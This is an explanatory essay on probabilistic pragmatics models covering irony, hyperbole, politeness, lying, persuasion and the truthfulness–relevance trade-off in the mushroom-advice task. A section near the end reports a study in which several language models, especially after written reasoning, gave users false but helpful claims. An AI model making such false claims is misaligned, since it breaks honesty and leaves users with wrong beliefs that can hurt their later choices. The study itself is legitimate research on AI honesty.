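Suppose someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard. The literal function returns 1 for "amazing". The functions for irony and hyperbole both return 0 for "amazing", but irony returns 1 for "terrible" and hyperbole returns 1 for "good". If each strategy allows only one meaning, the speaker and listener steps change nothing, and the result depends only on the strategy probabilities. A listener who thinks irony is 90% likely, and the other two strategies 5% each, will assign probability 0.90 to the weather being terrible.

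In this example, the modeller defines irony as meaning the opposite of what is said, as Grice did. The modeller also has to specify how likely irony is, although recognising irony is much of the listener's problem. In Kao and Goodman's model, the listener infers whether the speaker is being ironic.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that models with goals, including the affect model, are a special case of theirs. They treat each goal as a strategy. Its rhetorical function is the probability L0 gives a meaning when considering only what matters for that goal, divided by the meaning's prior and by a constant that keeps the result at 1 or below. L0 then multiplies the function by the prior, which cancels the division by the prior and restores the original model. This works whenever every meaning has a prior above zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because a finite set of meanings allows only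 a finite number of groupings by goal, while a rhetorical function can return any number between 0 and 1.

The proof shows that the new model is more general, but not that listeners can do without affect. A modeller first has to calculate the function for the affect goal and the strategy probabilities from the affect model. The affect model calculates how likely the buyer is to be conveying her feeling, whereas in the new model the modeller has to supply that probability.

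### How well it matches people

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared both models with people's answers in the price and weather experiments. The table gives the average gaps, so lower numbers are better:

| Model | Listener | Prices | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect and goals | L0 | – | 0.2377 |
| Affect and goals | L1 | 0.0436 | 0.1278 |
| Rhetorical strategies | L0 | 0.0438 | 0.1647 |
| Rhetorical strategies | L1 | 0.0467 | 0.1229 |

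For prices, they wrote the functions by hand. The function for hyperbole, for example, fits any actual price more than ten dollars below the stated one. They gave literal speech, hyperbole, understatement and halo a probability of one quarter each. The result is slightly worse than the affect model's. L0 did better than L1, so reasoning about the speaker made the result worse. They blame the equal probabilities, which make the listener consider understatement even when the stated price of a kettle is 51 dollars.

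On the weather data, the strategy model does better than the affect model by 0.005. This advantage is not impressive, because the strategy model was built partly from the answers it was meant to predict. A small neural network learned the model's rhetorical function from 60% of the data, and the strategy probabilities came from participants' own judgments of irony.

They also tested the approach with language models on 50 short stories like the one about the pupil, half ironic and half sincere, each with four possible meanings. Mistral-7B-Instruct supplied the probabilities, and Llama-8B generated other things the speaker might have said. Both models are small and far behind current ones, so the results are more informative about the method than about what language models can do now.

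For the ironic stories, Mistral on its own gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48, while every version with rhetorical strategies gave it more than 0.8. For the sincere stories, Mistral on its own gave the correct meaning 0.95, but the version with the best overall score gave it only 0.77, mainly because Mistral was poor at recognising sincerity. It put the probability of irony at 0.88 for the ironic stories and 0.45 for the sincere ones. The researchers also supplied the meaning of irony in the prompt, by telling Mistral to assume that an insincere character means the opposite of what they say.

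The recursion added little. The best overall score, 0.85, came from an L0 that used only the most likely strategy, and adding the speaker and L1 gave 0.84. The researchers then gave all four meanings equal prior probability. The probability that L1 gave the correct answer fell by 39% to 45%, depending on the version, and in the best version it fell from 0.84 to 0.51. They conclude that most of L1's gain came from the prior rather than from reasoning about the speaker.

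That prior was Mistral's estimate of the meaning from the story without the remark. A story about a pupil who has just done poorly in an exam already suggests what the teacher thinks of her. The researchers attribute the weakness of the recursion to Llama's alternatives, which were mostly literal paraphrases such as "Her scores were well below average." The speaker then has many equally good ways to express the correct meaning, so she is less likely to choose the ironic remark.

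The list of strategies is also an assumption. The researchers tried to do without it by automatically grouping similar sentences and treating each group as a strategy. This method gave the correct meaning 0.91 for the ironic stories but at most 0.41 for the sincere ones.

### The same kettle under each account

The three-price kettle example from the affect model shows how much a listener's conclusions depend on the speaker's reasons. The table gives those conclusions after the speaker says "It cost 10,000 dollars", with alpha set to 1. Only the affect model includes feelings, so for the others the last column shows what the listener would conclude about the speaker's feeling from the price alone.

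| Account | 50 dollars | 500 dollars | 10,000 dollars | She found it too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Affect and goals | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| "10,000" may also cover 500 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Words are 0.99 true or 0.01 true | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Four equally likely strategies | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| The speaker is known to be exaggerating | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.24 |

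If the modeller gives "10,000" a wider meaning, the listener infers that the kettle cost 500 dollars, but only because the modeller included 500 in that meaning and left out 50. With graded truth, the listener either takes the price literally or treats it as a slip, and if he treats it as a slip, he can't tell from it whether the kettle cost 50 or 500.

The listener who considers four strategies learns little more than that the price was below 10,000 dollars, even if he is sure that the speaker is exaggerating. The hyperbole function fits 50 as well as 500, so it doesn't capture that people usually exaggerate a price because it was high. Yet the four-strategy model matched people's price ratings almost as closely as the affect model did, which suggests that price ratings don't distinguish the two models well.

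Ratings of feeling are a better test, because Kao and colleagues' participants judged a buyer more annoyed if she exaggerated a price they already knew. Only the affect model can reproduce this, because in the models in the other rows, her words don't change the listener's estimate of her feeling once the listener knows what she paid.

A listener can therefore recognise a false statement as irony or exaggeration without knowing the speaker's reason, but he needs the reason to learn how she feels. When the friend complains about the restaurant, her feelings are much of the message. It is harder to say which feelings matter across a wider range of stories. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues left the affect model out of their 50-story test because they would have had to define a set of feelings for each story, so the test can't show whether modelling the speaker's reasons would have helped.

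## When does a speaker do better by saying something false?

The friend who complained about the restaurant said something false, but her listener ended up with true beliefs about the wait and her mood. Many other false statements leave the listener with false beliefs. A speaker may make them for good reasons, such as saving the listener trouble or sparing his feelings, or she may simply be lying.

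Asking whether the speaker believes her own words doesn't separate these cases. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal treatment of retraction, counts an assertion as honest if the speaker believes it and as dishonest otherwise. This correctly clears someone who passes on a mistake in good faith. But if we applied the test to the literal meaning of the restaurant remark, the friend would count as dishonest. It is more useful to ask what the listener ends up believing:

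| Case | Example | What the listener ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of speech | "It took a million years to get a table" | Something true |
| Useful simplification | "It's 3:10", at 3:08 | At worst, something slightly false that does him no harm |
| Polite untruth | "Your poem was good", about a poor poem | Something false that pleases him, unless he sees through it |
| Lie | "This car has never been in an accident", when it has | Something false that suits the speaker |

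### Rounding the time

Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will probably tell a stranger that it is 3:10. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber considered three reasons for this in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (2002). She may be saving effort, since many watches mark only every fifth minute. She may doubt that her watch is accurate. Or she may be helping the listener, who can use a round number more easily and whose plans probably start on the hour or half hour. As relevance theorists, they expected the third reason to matter even when the other two did not apply.

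To find out how often people round the time, experimenters asked people in public places in France what time it was. They didn't look at anyone's watch, so they had to estimate rounding from the answers. Without rounding, about 20% of answers would be multiples of five minutes by chance. They therefore estimated the share of people who rounded by subtracting 20 from the percentage of such answers and dividing by 80.

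When asked for the time at a university in Paris, 97% of male science students with analogue watches rounded it, as did 57% of those with digital watches. Laziness can't explain why people with digital watches rounded, because reading out the display would have been easier. In a shopping centre in Lille, where everyone in the study wore an analogue watch, 94% rounded when the experimenter simply asked for the time, but only 49% did when he held out a watch and said it was going wrong.

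In the third experiment, in the Luxembourg Gardens, the experimenter mentioned an appointment. The rounding rate was 97% among people who gave a time 16 to 30 minutes before it, and 75% among those who gave a time within the last 14 minutes. Each minute matters more as the appointment gets closer. If the appointment is at 3:30, a two-minute error is about a tenth of the time left at 3:08 and all of the time left at 3:28.

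These results show that many speakers adjust their precision to what the listener needs, even when he hasn't said what that is. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more than strict truthfulness, but their data don't go that far. They recorded what people said but not what a listener would have understood. Because of the pragmatic halo, a listener may take "3:10" to mean "about 3:10", in which case he forms no false belief and the speaker has given up very little truth. Measuring how much truth people will give up requires a task in which a statement can be both clearly false and clearly useful.

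### Advice about mushrooms

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) designed such a task in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*. They argue that the long dispute over whether truthfulness or relevance governs conversation arose because some models score an utterance by what the listener then believes and others by what the listener then does. In their model, the speaker's utility depends on both.

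In the task, the speaker is a guide who advises tourists on which mushroom to pick. Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern, and its value is the sum of the two. In the version that Linglib encodes, green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1. Only the guide knows these values. She may make one claim about the value of one feature, such as "Spots are +1". With six features and five possible values, she has 30 claims to choose from.

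The truthfulness utility, U_T, is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The relevance utility, U_R, is a decision-theoretic utility, which means that it scores a claim by how good the listener's choice is likely to be after hearing it:

$$U_R(u \mid s, A) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi_L(a \mid u, A) \, R(a, s)$$

Here *A* is the set of mushrooms on offer, R(a, s) is the real value of mushroom *a*, and π_L(a | u, A) is the probability that the tourist picks it. He believes the claim, assumes a value of 0 for every feature he hasn't heard about, and favours the mushrooms that now seem best:

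$$\pi_L(a \mid u, A) \propto \exp\big(\beta_L \, R_L(a, u)\big)$$

R_L(a, u) is the value he expects, and β_L does for his choices what alpha does for the speaker's words.

Suppose a tourist can choose between a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a red solid one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. With β_L at 1, his choices depend on what the guide tells him as follows:

| What the guide says | True? | Picks red spotted | Picks red solid | Picks blue striped | Average value |
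|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is +2" | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| "Blue is −2" | Yes | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| "Spots are +2" | No | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The guide could truthfully say "Green is +2", but that wouldn't help the tourist, because none of the available mushrooms is green. Saying "Spots are +2" would be false, but it would help more than anything else the guide could say, because it steers the tourist firmly to the best mushroom. He would then have a false belief about spots, but in this choice it only helps him.

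The example depends on two assumptions. The guide can't say "Take the red spotted one", which would be true to her knowledge and more helpful. The tourist also chooses rather erratically, and a stronger claim makes up for that. If he always picked the mushroom that seemed best, "Spots are +1" would work as well as the exaggeration. False statements are useful in this model when the available true ones are too weak or too narrow to have the right effect.

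The combined model weighs the two utilities against each other, where λ is the weight on relevance and C(u) is the cost of the utterance:

$$U_C(u \mid s, A) = \lambda \, U_R(u \mid s, A) + (1 - \lambda) \, U_T(u \mid s) - C(u)$$

λ ranges from 0, where the guide cares only about telling the truth, to 1, where the guide cares only about the tourist's choice. A false statement has infinitely bad utility for the basic RSA speaker, but for this speaker it loses a fixed 2 points on truthfulness. In the example, "Spots are +2" beats the best true claim by only 0.19 on relevance, so a guide would prefer it only if λ were above about 0.91.

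That threshold depends on the units used for the mushrooms' values. If the researchers scored the same mushrooms in tenths of a point, so that green was worth 20, and the tourist behaved as before, the threshold would fall to 0.51. A fitted λ of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a speaker values truth and usefulness equally. Comparing λ between groups who did the same task is safer.

### When a helpful falsehood does harm later

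The tourist's false belief about spots will also affect his later choices. Suppose he next chooses between a blue spotted mushroom worth −1 and a red solid one worth 0. If he believes that spots are worth 2, he picks the blue one 88% of the time, compared with 73% if he had heard the truth.

Two years earlier, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had simulated this problem with nine objects that varied in shape and colour. The speaker sends one message, and the simulation scores the listener both on the choice at hand and on all 84 possible choices among three objects:

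| What the speaker aims for | Share of true messages | Average value, choice at hand | Average value, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A good choice among the three objects present | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| A good choice among all nine objects | 0.53 | – | 0.95 |

A speaker who considers only the three objects present says something false almost two-thirds of the time, and the listener does much better in that choice. But in other choices, the listener does slightly worse than if the speaker had picked a true message at random. A speaker who considers all nine objects tells the truth more often and gives much more useful advice. If that speaker always sends the best message instead of just favouring it, she sends only true messages, and the average value over all choices rises to 1.28.

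In these simulations, saying something false helps mainly when the speaker considers only one of several decisions. The difference is similar to that between a teacher who simplifies for an exam and one who simplifies for a career.

The simulated listeners also took every message literally, which real listeners might not do for long. Suppose the guide says "Spots are +2" whether spots are worth 1 or 2, and the tourist knows this and considers both equally likely. He then expects spots to be worth 1.5, and the average value of his choice in the three-mushroom example falls from 0.47 to 0.23. "Blue is −2", which is true, would now help him more. The gain from exaggerating therefore depends on the listener not expecting it.

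### What people chose to say

Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments on the mushroom task in 2023. In one, participants chose freely among the 30 claims. In the other, they saw a single claim and indicated whether they would say it or stay silent, which often forced them to choose between truth and usefulness. Some participants received instructions that favoured truthfulness, some received instructions that favoured relevance, and the rest received neither. Linglib lists the values of λ that fitted each group best:

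| Instructions | Free choice of claim | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring truthfulness | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Favouring relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Without special instructions, people maximised neither utility alone. When the two conflicted, people were more willing to make a false claim the more it would help, rather than following a rule such as "never say anything false". The order of the three groups was the same in both experiments, which is good evidence that λ measures something real about how people weigh the two goals. But its neutral value changed from 0.55 to 0.75 between the tasks, so, like alpha, it isn't a fixed property of people.

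Relevance theory doesn't clearly predict λ = 1, so Linglib's entry on the study is too quick to say that it does and that the experiments refute it. A speaker with λ = 1 doesn't care what the tourist believes as long as he chooses well. But Van der Henst and colleagues hold that a relevant utterance must lead the listener to true conclusions, even if the sentence itself is false, and a tourist who concludes that spots are worth 2 has drawn a false conclusion. The experiments do show that people want more than a good choice by the listener. Part of that could be a wish for him to have accurate beliefs, which relevance theory also requires, and part a reluctance to utter false sentences, which the theory doesn't predict. The truthfulness utility of 1 or −1 doesn't separate the two motives, because it depends only on whether the claim is literally true.

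### Sparing someone's feelings

A polite speaker cares about how the listener feels as well as what he believes or does, so RSA models of politeness add a social utility. *The alignment model of indirect communication* gives the usual form, in which the speaker's utility is a weighted sum of being informative and pleasing the listener. In its example, Alex asks Bo, "How was my poem?" and Bo answers, "It was not bad!"

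Suppose poems deserve from zero to three stars, all equally likely, and this one deserves one. To allow for white lies, the words have to be true to a degree, as in Degen and colleagues' model. Let each description have the value 0.95 for the ratings it fits and 0.05 for the others. "Bad" fits zero and one star, "good" fits two and three, and "wasn't terrible" fits everything but zero. A literal listener would then conclude:

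| What the speaker says | Probability of the true rating | Stars the listener expects |
|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| "It was good" | 0.03 | 2.4 |

The informative utility is the logarithm of the first figure, and the social utility is the second. A speaker who puts more than 79% of the weight on being informative does best with "bad". One who puts less than 14% on it does best with "good", which is a white lie. Between those weights, the best choice is "It wasn't terrible", which is true and sounds kind because it does not rule out higher ratings.

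Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, propose that speakers have a third goal, which is to present themselves in a good light. A speaker who can't be fully truthful and fully kind at once can at least show that she cares about both. If φ is the weight she wants the listener to think she gives to being informative, with the rest going to kindness, the utility is:

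$$U(u) = \omega_1 \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + \omega_2 \, E_{L_0}[\text{stars} \mid u] + \omega_3 \ln P_{L_1}(\varphi \mid u)$$

The three ω are the weights of the three goals. E is the average number of stars the literal listener expects, and the last term is the self-presentational utility. To calculate this utility, the speaker has to imagine a pragmatic listener who infers her motives from her words, so she reasons one level deeper than S1.

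In the poem example, suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to give a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to being informative, and alpha is 3. After "It was good", the listener assigns a probability of only 0.28 to the balanced weight of 0.5, because the remark is typical of someone who is just being nice. That probability is 0.37 after "It was bad" and 0.41 after "It wasn't terrible". So although the indirect answer conveys little about the poem, it is the best of the three at conveying that the speaker is trying to be both honest and kind.

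Yoon and colleagues compared the model with what people chose to say in socially awkward situations, especially their use of negated descriptions such as "It wasn't bad". The full model predicted these choices with high accuracy and did better than versions with only one or two of the goals. In the poem example, however, two goals already produce the indirect answer over a wide range of weights, so the evidence for the third goal is that it helps the model fit people's choices more closely, not that people speak indirectly.

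Carcassi and Franke offer a rival explanation in *How to handle the truth* (2023), which treats politeness as strategic truth-stretching. Their speaker has two competing goals, to be sufficiently truthful and informative and to be kind. She first chooses what content to convey, which may be a little more favorable than the truth, and then chooses words for it as any pragmatic speaker would. For a one-star poem, she might decide to convey two stars. The model explains indirect language by the tension between these goals, without assuming that she thinks about how she comes across.

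The two accounts place politeness at different stages of speaking. For Yoon and colleagues, listeners can learn something about the speaker's motives from her choice of words itself, whereas for Carcassi and Franke, the speaker has already settled the compromise before she looks for words. Finding that a three-goal model outperforms its simpler versions can't decide between the accounts, because none of those versions separates the choice of content from the choice of words. A better test would ask listeners what they infer about the speaker. Earlier work on white lies offers some evidence that they infer a good deal, since people who heard a speaker call a good talk "amazing" concluded that she was being nice.

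That inference also limits how much a polite untruth can mislead. A listener who expects kindness will discount the praise. If he discounts it enough, he ends up with a roughly accurate view of his poem, knows that the speaker wanted to be kind, and is no more deceived than he would be by a figure of speech.

### When the listener can't assume cooperation

Unlike all these speakers, a liar doesn't have the listener's interests at heart. The basic pragmatic listener has no defence against her because he assumes that the speaker wants him to know the truth.

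Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a used car has never been in an accident, and the seller says that it hasn't. A literal listener would be certain. A more careful one considers whether the seller is honest. An honest seller says this only if it is true, while a dishonest one says it regardless. If the buyer thinks it 90% likely that the seller is honest, his probability rises from 0.80 to 0.98. At 50% it rises to 0.89. If he is sure that she is dishonest, it stays at 0.80. A lie therefore works only on listeners who think the speaker might be honest, and it works better the more likely they think that is.

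Speakers with an agenda can also mislead without saying anything false. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, extended RSA to speakers who argue for a particular view. The journal version, *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, gives the speaker a goal state *s\**, which she wants the listener to believe in whether or not it is the true state *s*:

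$$U(u \mid s, s^*) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + \beta \ln P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)$$

The number β measures how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. When β is 0, she is the ordinary RSA speaker. Because the formula keeps the ordinary informative term, she never says anything literally false, but she selects the true statements that favour her side.

A listener who knows that a speaker is choosing evidence to persuade them should be suspicious of weak arguments. For example, a manager might think a job applicant equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones have excellent results, while 90% of strong applicants and 80% of weak ones are punctual. If the manager asks the applicant's referee about punctuality and hears that the applicant is always on time, the probability that he is strong rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. But if a referee who wants him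 to get the job could have mentioned anything and chose punctuality, she presumably had no excellent results to report. The probability then falls to 0.22, even though her remark is true and favourable.

Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett and colleagues tested their explanation with a game called the Stick Contest and found that weak evidence for a claim makes listeners believe it less when they expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them. Listeners reason as they do when they infer "not all" from "some", but they assume the speaker has a different goal.

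People also seem reasonably good at allowing for a speaker's motives. In two experiments with 626 and 555 American participants, *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) presented financial, property and medical decisions and varied the advisers' incentives and intentions. The participants' conclusions closely tracked a rational model that combines incentives and intentions.

Speakers with an incentive to mislead do not always do so. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, a laboratory study, senders could say anything about which of three states was the real one, and some of them misreported it. Yet in each state they sent the true message most often, and they told the truth more often than standard game theory predicts, as in earlier experiments. A listener who dismissed everything such a speaker said would lose information.

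*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) applies similar reasoning to false news. It models the reader as an RSA listener who can track only so many levels of a speaker's intentions, use only some of their own background knowledge and recall only so many similar claims. In this model, somewhat sophisticated readers can be worse off than naive ones, because a reader who thinks about what "everyone knows" may treat an insinuation as evidence of a consensus, while one who takes in only the literal claim will not.

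The evidence for this is weak so far, and Madhyastha describes the paper as work in progress. The data are two collections of claims, 12,836 in one and 36,534 in the other, that fact-checkers had labelled true or false. These labels can be used to test whether the model identifies false claims, but they don't record who believed them. Most of the model's success came from the part that handles prior knowledge, such as a speaker's record of accuracy, rather than from its reasoning about intentions.

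### Exaggerating to get more

*Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* calls hyperbole dishonest when the speaker wants the listener to believe the exaggeration, as when a child who is fairly hungry tells a parent, "I am so very hungry." Unlike the restaurant remark, which depends on the listener not believing it, the child's remark works only if the parent believes it.

The paper models this as a signalling game with three states, 0, 1/2 and 1, which could stand for degrees of hunger. The parent wants to give exactly as much food as the child needs, while the child sometimes wants more. Suppose everyone starts with a separate word for each state, and a child at 1/2 wants the full amount. She can get it by using the strongest word. Once children do this regularly, a parent who hears that word can't tell whether the child is at 1/2 or 1, and may give 3/4. A child at 1/2 still gets more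 than by telling the truth, so she continues to exaggerate. A child at 1 loses out, because no word will now get her more than 3/4.

In simulations, populations of speakers and listeners lost words in this way as their interests diverged. They usually kept all three words when their interests differed very little, kept two when the difference was moderate, and used a single word for everything, which conveys nothing, when it was large. The author, Madison Krieger, connects this to intensifiers such as "very" and "so", which English speakers wear out and replace. The parallel is suggestive, but an intensifier could also lose force through honest hyperbole, because listeners who recognise an exaggeration learn to expect less of the word.

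### Honesty and helpfulness in language models

Developers of chatbots usually want them to be both honest and helpful, and the mushroom task can put these aims in conflict. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the task to seven language models. They defined honesty as the truthfulness utility and helpfulness as the relevance utility, then estimated λ for each model from its answers. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models all date from early 2024 or before and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

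The prompt supplied the value of every feature, so a false claim couldn't come from ignorance. Each model played the guide and gave 30 answers for each set of mushrooms. In one condition it answered directly, and in the other it first wrote out its reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. These were the estimates of λ when the models chose freely among the 30 claims:

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
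|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

When they reasoned in writing first, four of the seven models shifted strongly towards helpfulness. Most of the seven also made more false claims, and far more of those claims were helpful. The LLaMA and Mixtral models' reasoning focused on what would help the tourist, which may have led them to neglect truthfulness. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth in this task and were still generally helpful, so the task didn't force the smaller models to give up truthfulness. The two GPT-4 models' λ of about a third is closer to that of people whose instructions favoured truthfulness (0.35) than to that of people with neutral instructions (0.55).

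Two of the pairs in the table compare plain models with LLaMA 2 Chat and Mixtral Instruct, their versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce answers that people rate highly. This training made both models more truthful and more helpful, although λ went up in one and down in the other. A model can improve at both aims whichever way λ moves, because λ measures only the balance between them.

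When the models had to either say a given claim or stay silent, the versions without this training favoured helpfulness over honesty, and the training made them more balanced. Liu and colleagues also added instructions that stressed either honesty or helpfulness. People adjust sensibly to such instructions, but the smaller models didn't. Mixtral Instruct became less truthful when told to be honest, and LLaMA 2 Chat became less helpful when told to be helpful.

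GPT-4 Turbo behaved most like people when it reasoned first. It was more willing to make a true claim the more useful the claim was. With a neutral prompt, it refused to make false claims however useful they were, whereas people were more willing to make them the more useful they were. It behaved like people who were given no special instructions only when its prompt told it to focus on helpfulness.

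Liu and colleagues then replaced the mushrooms with houses in a new town and dishes in a restaurant. They tested only the three GPT models, which gave more weight to honesty than they had with mushrooms. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, they gave almost no weight to helpfulness. GPT-4 Turbo still made false claims about houses when the prompt stressed helpfulness, though less often than people did about mushrooms.

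It isn't clear that an assistant should aim to match people here. The researchers leave open which balance it should strike, and the tourist in the mushroom task makes only one choice, which is when false advice looks best. Someone who asks an assistant about houses will probably use the answer again, when comparing other houses or advising a friend. That is closer to the 2021 simulation in which the speaker considered all nine objects and the best messages were true.

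## What do the models' good fits show about human understanding?

A high correlation between an RSA model's predictions and people's answers is evidence that people reason like the model only if simpler explanations fit worse. Frank and Goodman's listener model predicted answers far better than the prior alone, but the prior is too easy to beat because it doesn't take into account the word the speaker used. A fairer comparison would be with a model that includes what the words mean and which objects stand out, but no reasoning about the speaker.

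### A listener who ignores the speaker's reasons

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) tested such a rival in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. Their baseline listener rules out the objects the word doesn't fit and chooses among the rest according to the prior. It is the literal listener, L0, with a prior measured from people's guesses.

They first re-examined the displays from the 2012 study. In about a third of the trials the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Only about 17% were like the blue square, where thinking about the speaker could single out one object. Any model that includes the words' literal meanings would therefore do well on most of the data.

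They then ran the game again on Mechanical Turk with a wider range of displays, 24 conditions in all, and kept the answers of 3,374 people, who each did one trial as a speaker, as a listener or in the task that measured the prior. These were the correlations with the listeners' choices:

| Conditions in the first experiment | Baseline | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Without predictions of 0 or 100% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
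| Only those where the two models disagree | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The baseline did significantly better in every row. One display shows why. It held two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the listener heard "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", which fits nothing else. With alpha at 1, S1 says "blue" 25% of the time for the mitt and 40% of the time for a boot, so without a prior L1 would give the mitt a probability of only 0.24. But the mitt is the odd one out, and 69% of the people in the prior task chose it. With that prior, RSA gives the mitt 0.58 and the baseline gives it 0.69, while 79% of listeners in the experiment chose it. Reasoning about the speaker moves RSA's prediction away from people's choices, and the prior moves it back toward them. In displays of this kind, RSA without its measured prior correlated with people's choices at −0.99.

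Displays like the blue square gave mixed results. In the first experiment, listeners who heard a colour word split almost evenly between the two candidates. In two later experiments, listeners chose the object that RSA favours 64% and 61% of the time after a colour word, but only 45% and 37% of the time after a shape word. Neither model explains the difference. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* suggests that people expect a noun for an object, so a lone adjective such as "blue" may make them stop and think. Across the three experiments, listeners showed signs of reasoning about the speaker in two of the 24 conditions. Speakers, however, chose informative words, and their choices correlated with S1's at 0.93.

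The baseline isn't entirely free of pragmatics. Sikos and colleagues accept that the guesses behind the prior may already reflect what speakers tend to talk about. Degen cites their study as evidence that the prior matters a lot in reference games, which RSA allows for. But neither point supports the claim that listeners consider what the speaker could have said instead, because that part of the model made the fit worse. A fairer objection is that these participants saw a single word from a stranger and spent about 16 seconds on it, and richer conversation might give people more reason to think about the speaker.

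The result doesn't carry over directly to figures of speech, because a baseline listener who hears that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars believes it and fails at once. The equivalent for prices would be a listener who knows that people exaggerate but doesn't consider why this speaker chose these words. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built a listener close to this, an L0 with rhetorical strategies, and it matched the price ratings slightly better than their L1.

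### Adding one word

The modeller writes the states, alternatives, goals and costs by hand, and these choices can change the model's answer as much as the reasoning does. Degen works through the cookie example with four cookies on the plate and every number from none to four equally likely. Suppose the speaker says that Alex ate "some", alpha is 1 and all words cost the same. The listener's conclusion depends on which other words the speaker could have used:

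| Other words available | Ate 1 | Ate 2 | Ate 3 | Ate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| "all" and "three" | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "all", "one", "two" and "three" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the speaker could also have said "three", meaning exactly three, the listener who hears "some" lowers the probability that Alex ate three cookies from 0.31 to 0.08, because a speaker who knew that Alex ate three would probably have said so. If the speaker can use every number, she has an exact word for each state and is equally unlikely to say "some" whenever it is true. The listener then learns only the literal meaning of "some", and the implicature disappears.

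People seem to take such alternatives into account. In experiments that Degen reviews, participants found "some" a less natural description of a small number of things when number words were available. Models that include number words and "few" among the alternatives also fit people's answers better. But RSA doesn't predict which words belong among the alternatives, and Degen writes that it "simply is not a theory of alternatives". She considers this an advantage because researchers can use the model to compare different sets of alternatives. However, they can also always blame a poor fit on the set they chose. Scontras and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field had no settled practice for choosing alternative utterances, although an experiment's fixed set of answers often determines the choice. Systems that use language models raise the question of what happens when a program generates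 the alternatives.

The modeller also has to decide how the model's probabilities relate to what participants do. If an experiment asks whether a sentence is true of a picture, some researchers compare the answers with the listener's beliefs and others with the speaker's probability of saying the sentence. Slider ratings need a further assumption about how people use sliders, like the fitted power that flattened the predictions for kettle prices. Scontras and colleagues add that researchers can't easily manipulate alpha, because telling participants that a speaker is more or less rational invites other inferences.

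A correlation computed at a model's best-fitting settings doesn't penalize the model for its freedom to adjust them. Scontras and colleagues recommend Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model, averaged over all the settings it allowed beforehand. A model that fits well at only a few settings scores poorly. Bayes factors don't remove the problem of alternatives, since researchers can compare only the models that somebody has written down.

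### Who is the average listener?

Most of the studies compare a model with the average of many people's answers, which may not describe any individual. Franke and Degen illustrate this with attitudes to risk. If half of a group seeks risk and the other half avoids it to the same extent, the group is neutral on average, but an explanation of why neutrality is rational would not apply to any of its members.

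In their own experiments, 51 listeners and 50 speakers each completed 66 trials with pictures of robots and monsters in hats and scarves. A model in which everyone was S1 or L1 matched the average choices with a correlation of 0.997. They then estimated what type of reasoner each person was:

| Type of listener | Simple displays | Complex displays | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | Guesses | Guesses | 30% |
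| Imagines a speaker who picks true messages at random | Solves them | Guesses | 56% |
| L1, who imagines an informative speaker | Solves them | Solves them | 14% |

A group's average can fit L1 even when hardly anyone in the group reasons as L1 does. If 86% of the listeners guess on complex displays and 14% always choose correctly, the group is right 57% of the time, as it was in the experiment, which is almost what L1 predicts. On simple displays, the same idealised types would be right 85% of the time. The observed figure was 77%, presumably because real people are less consistent.

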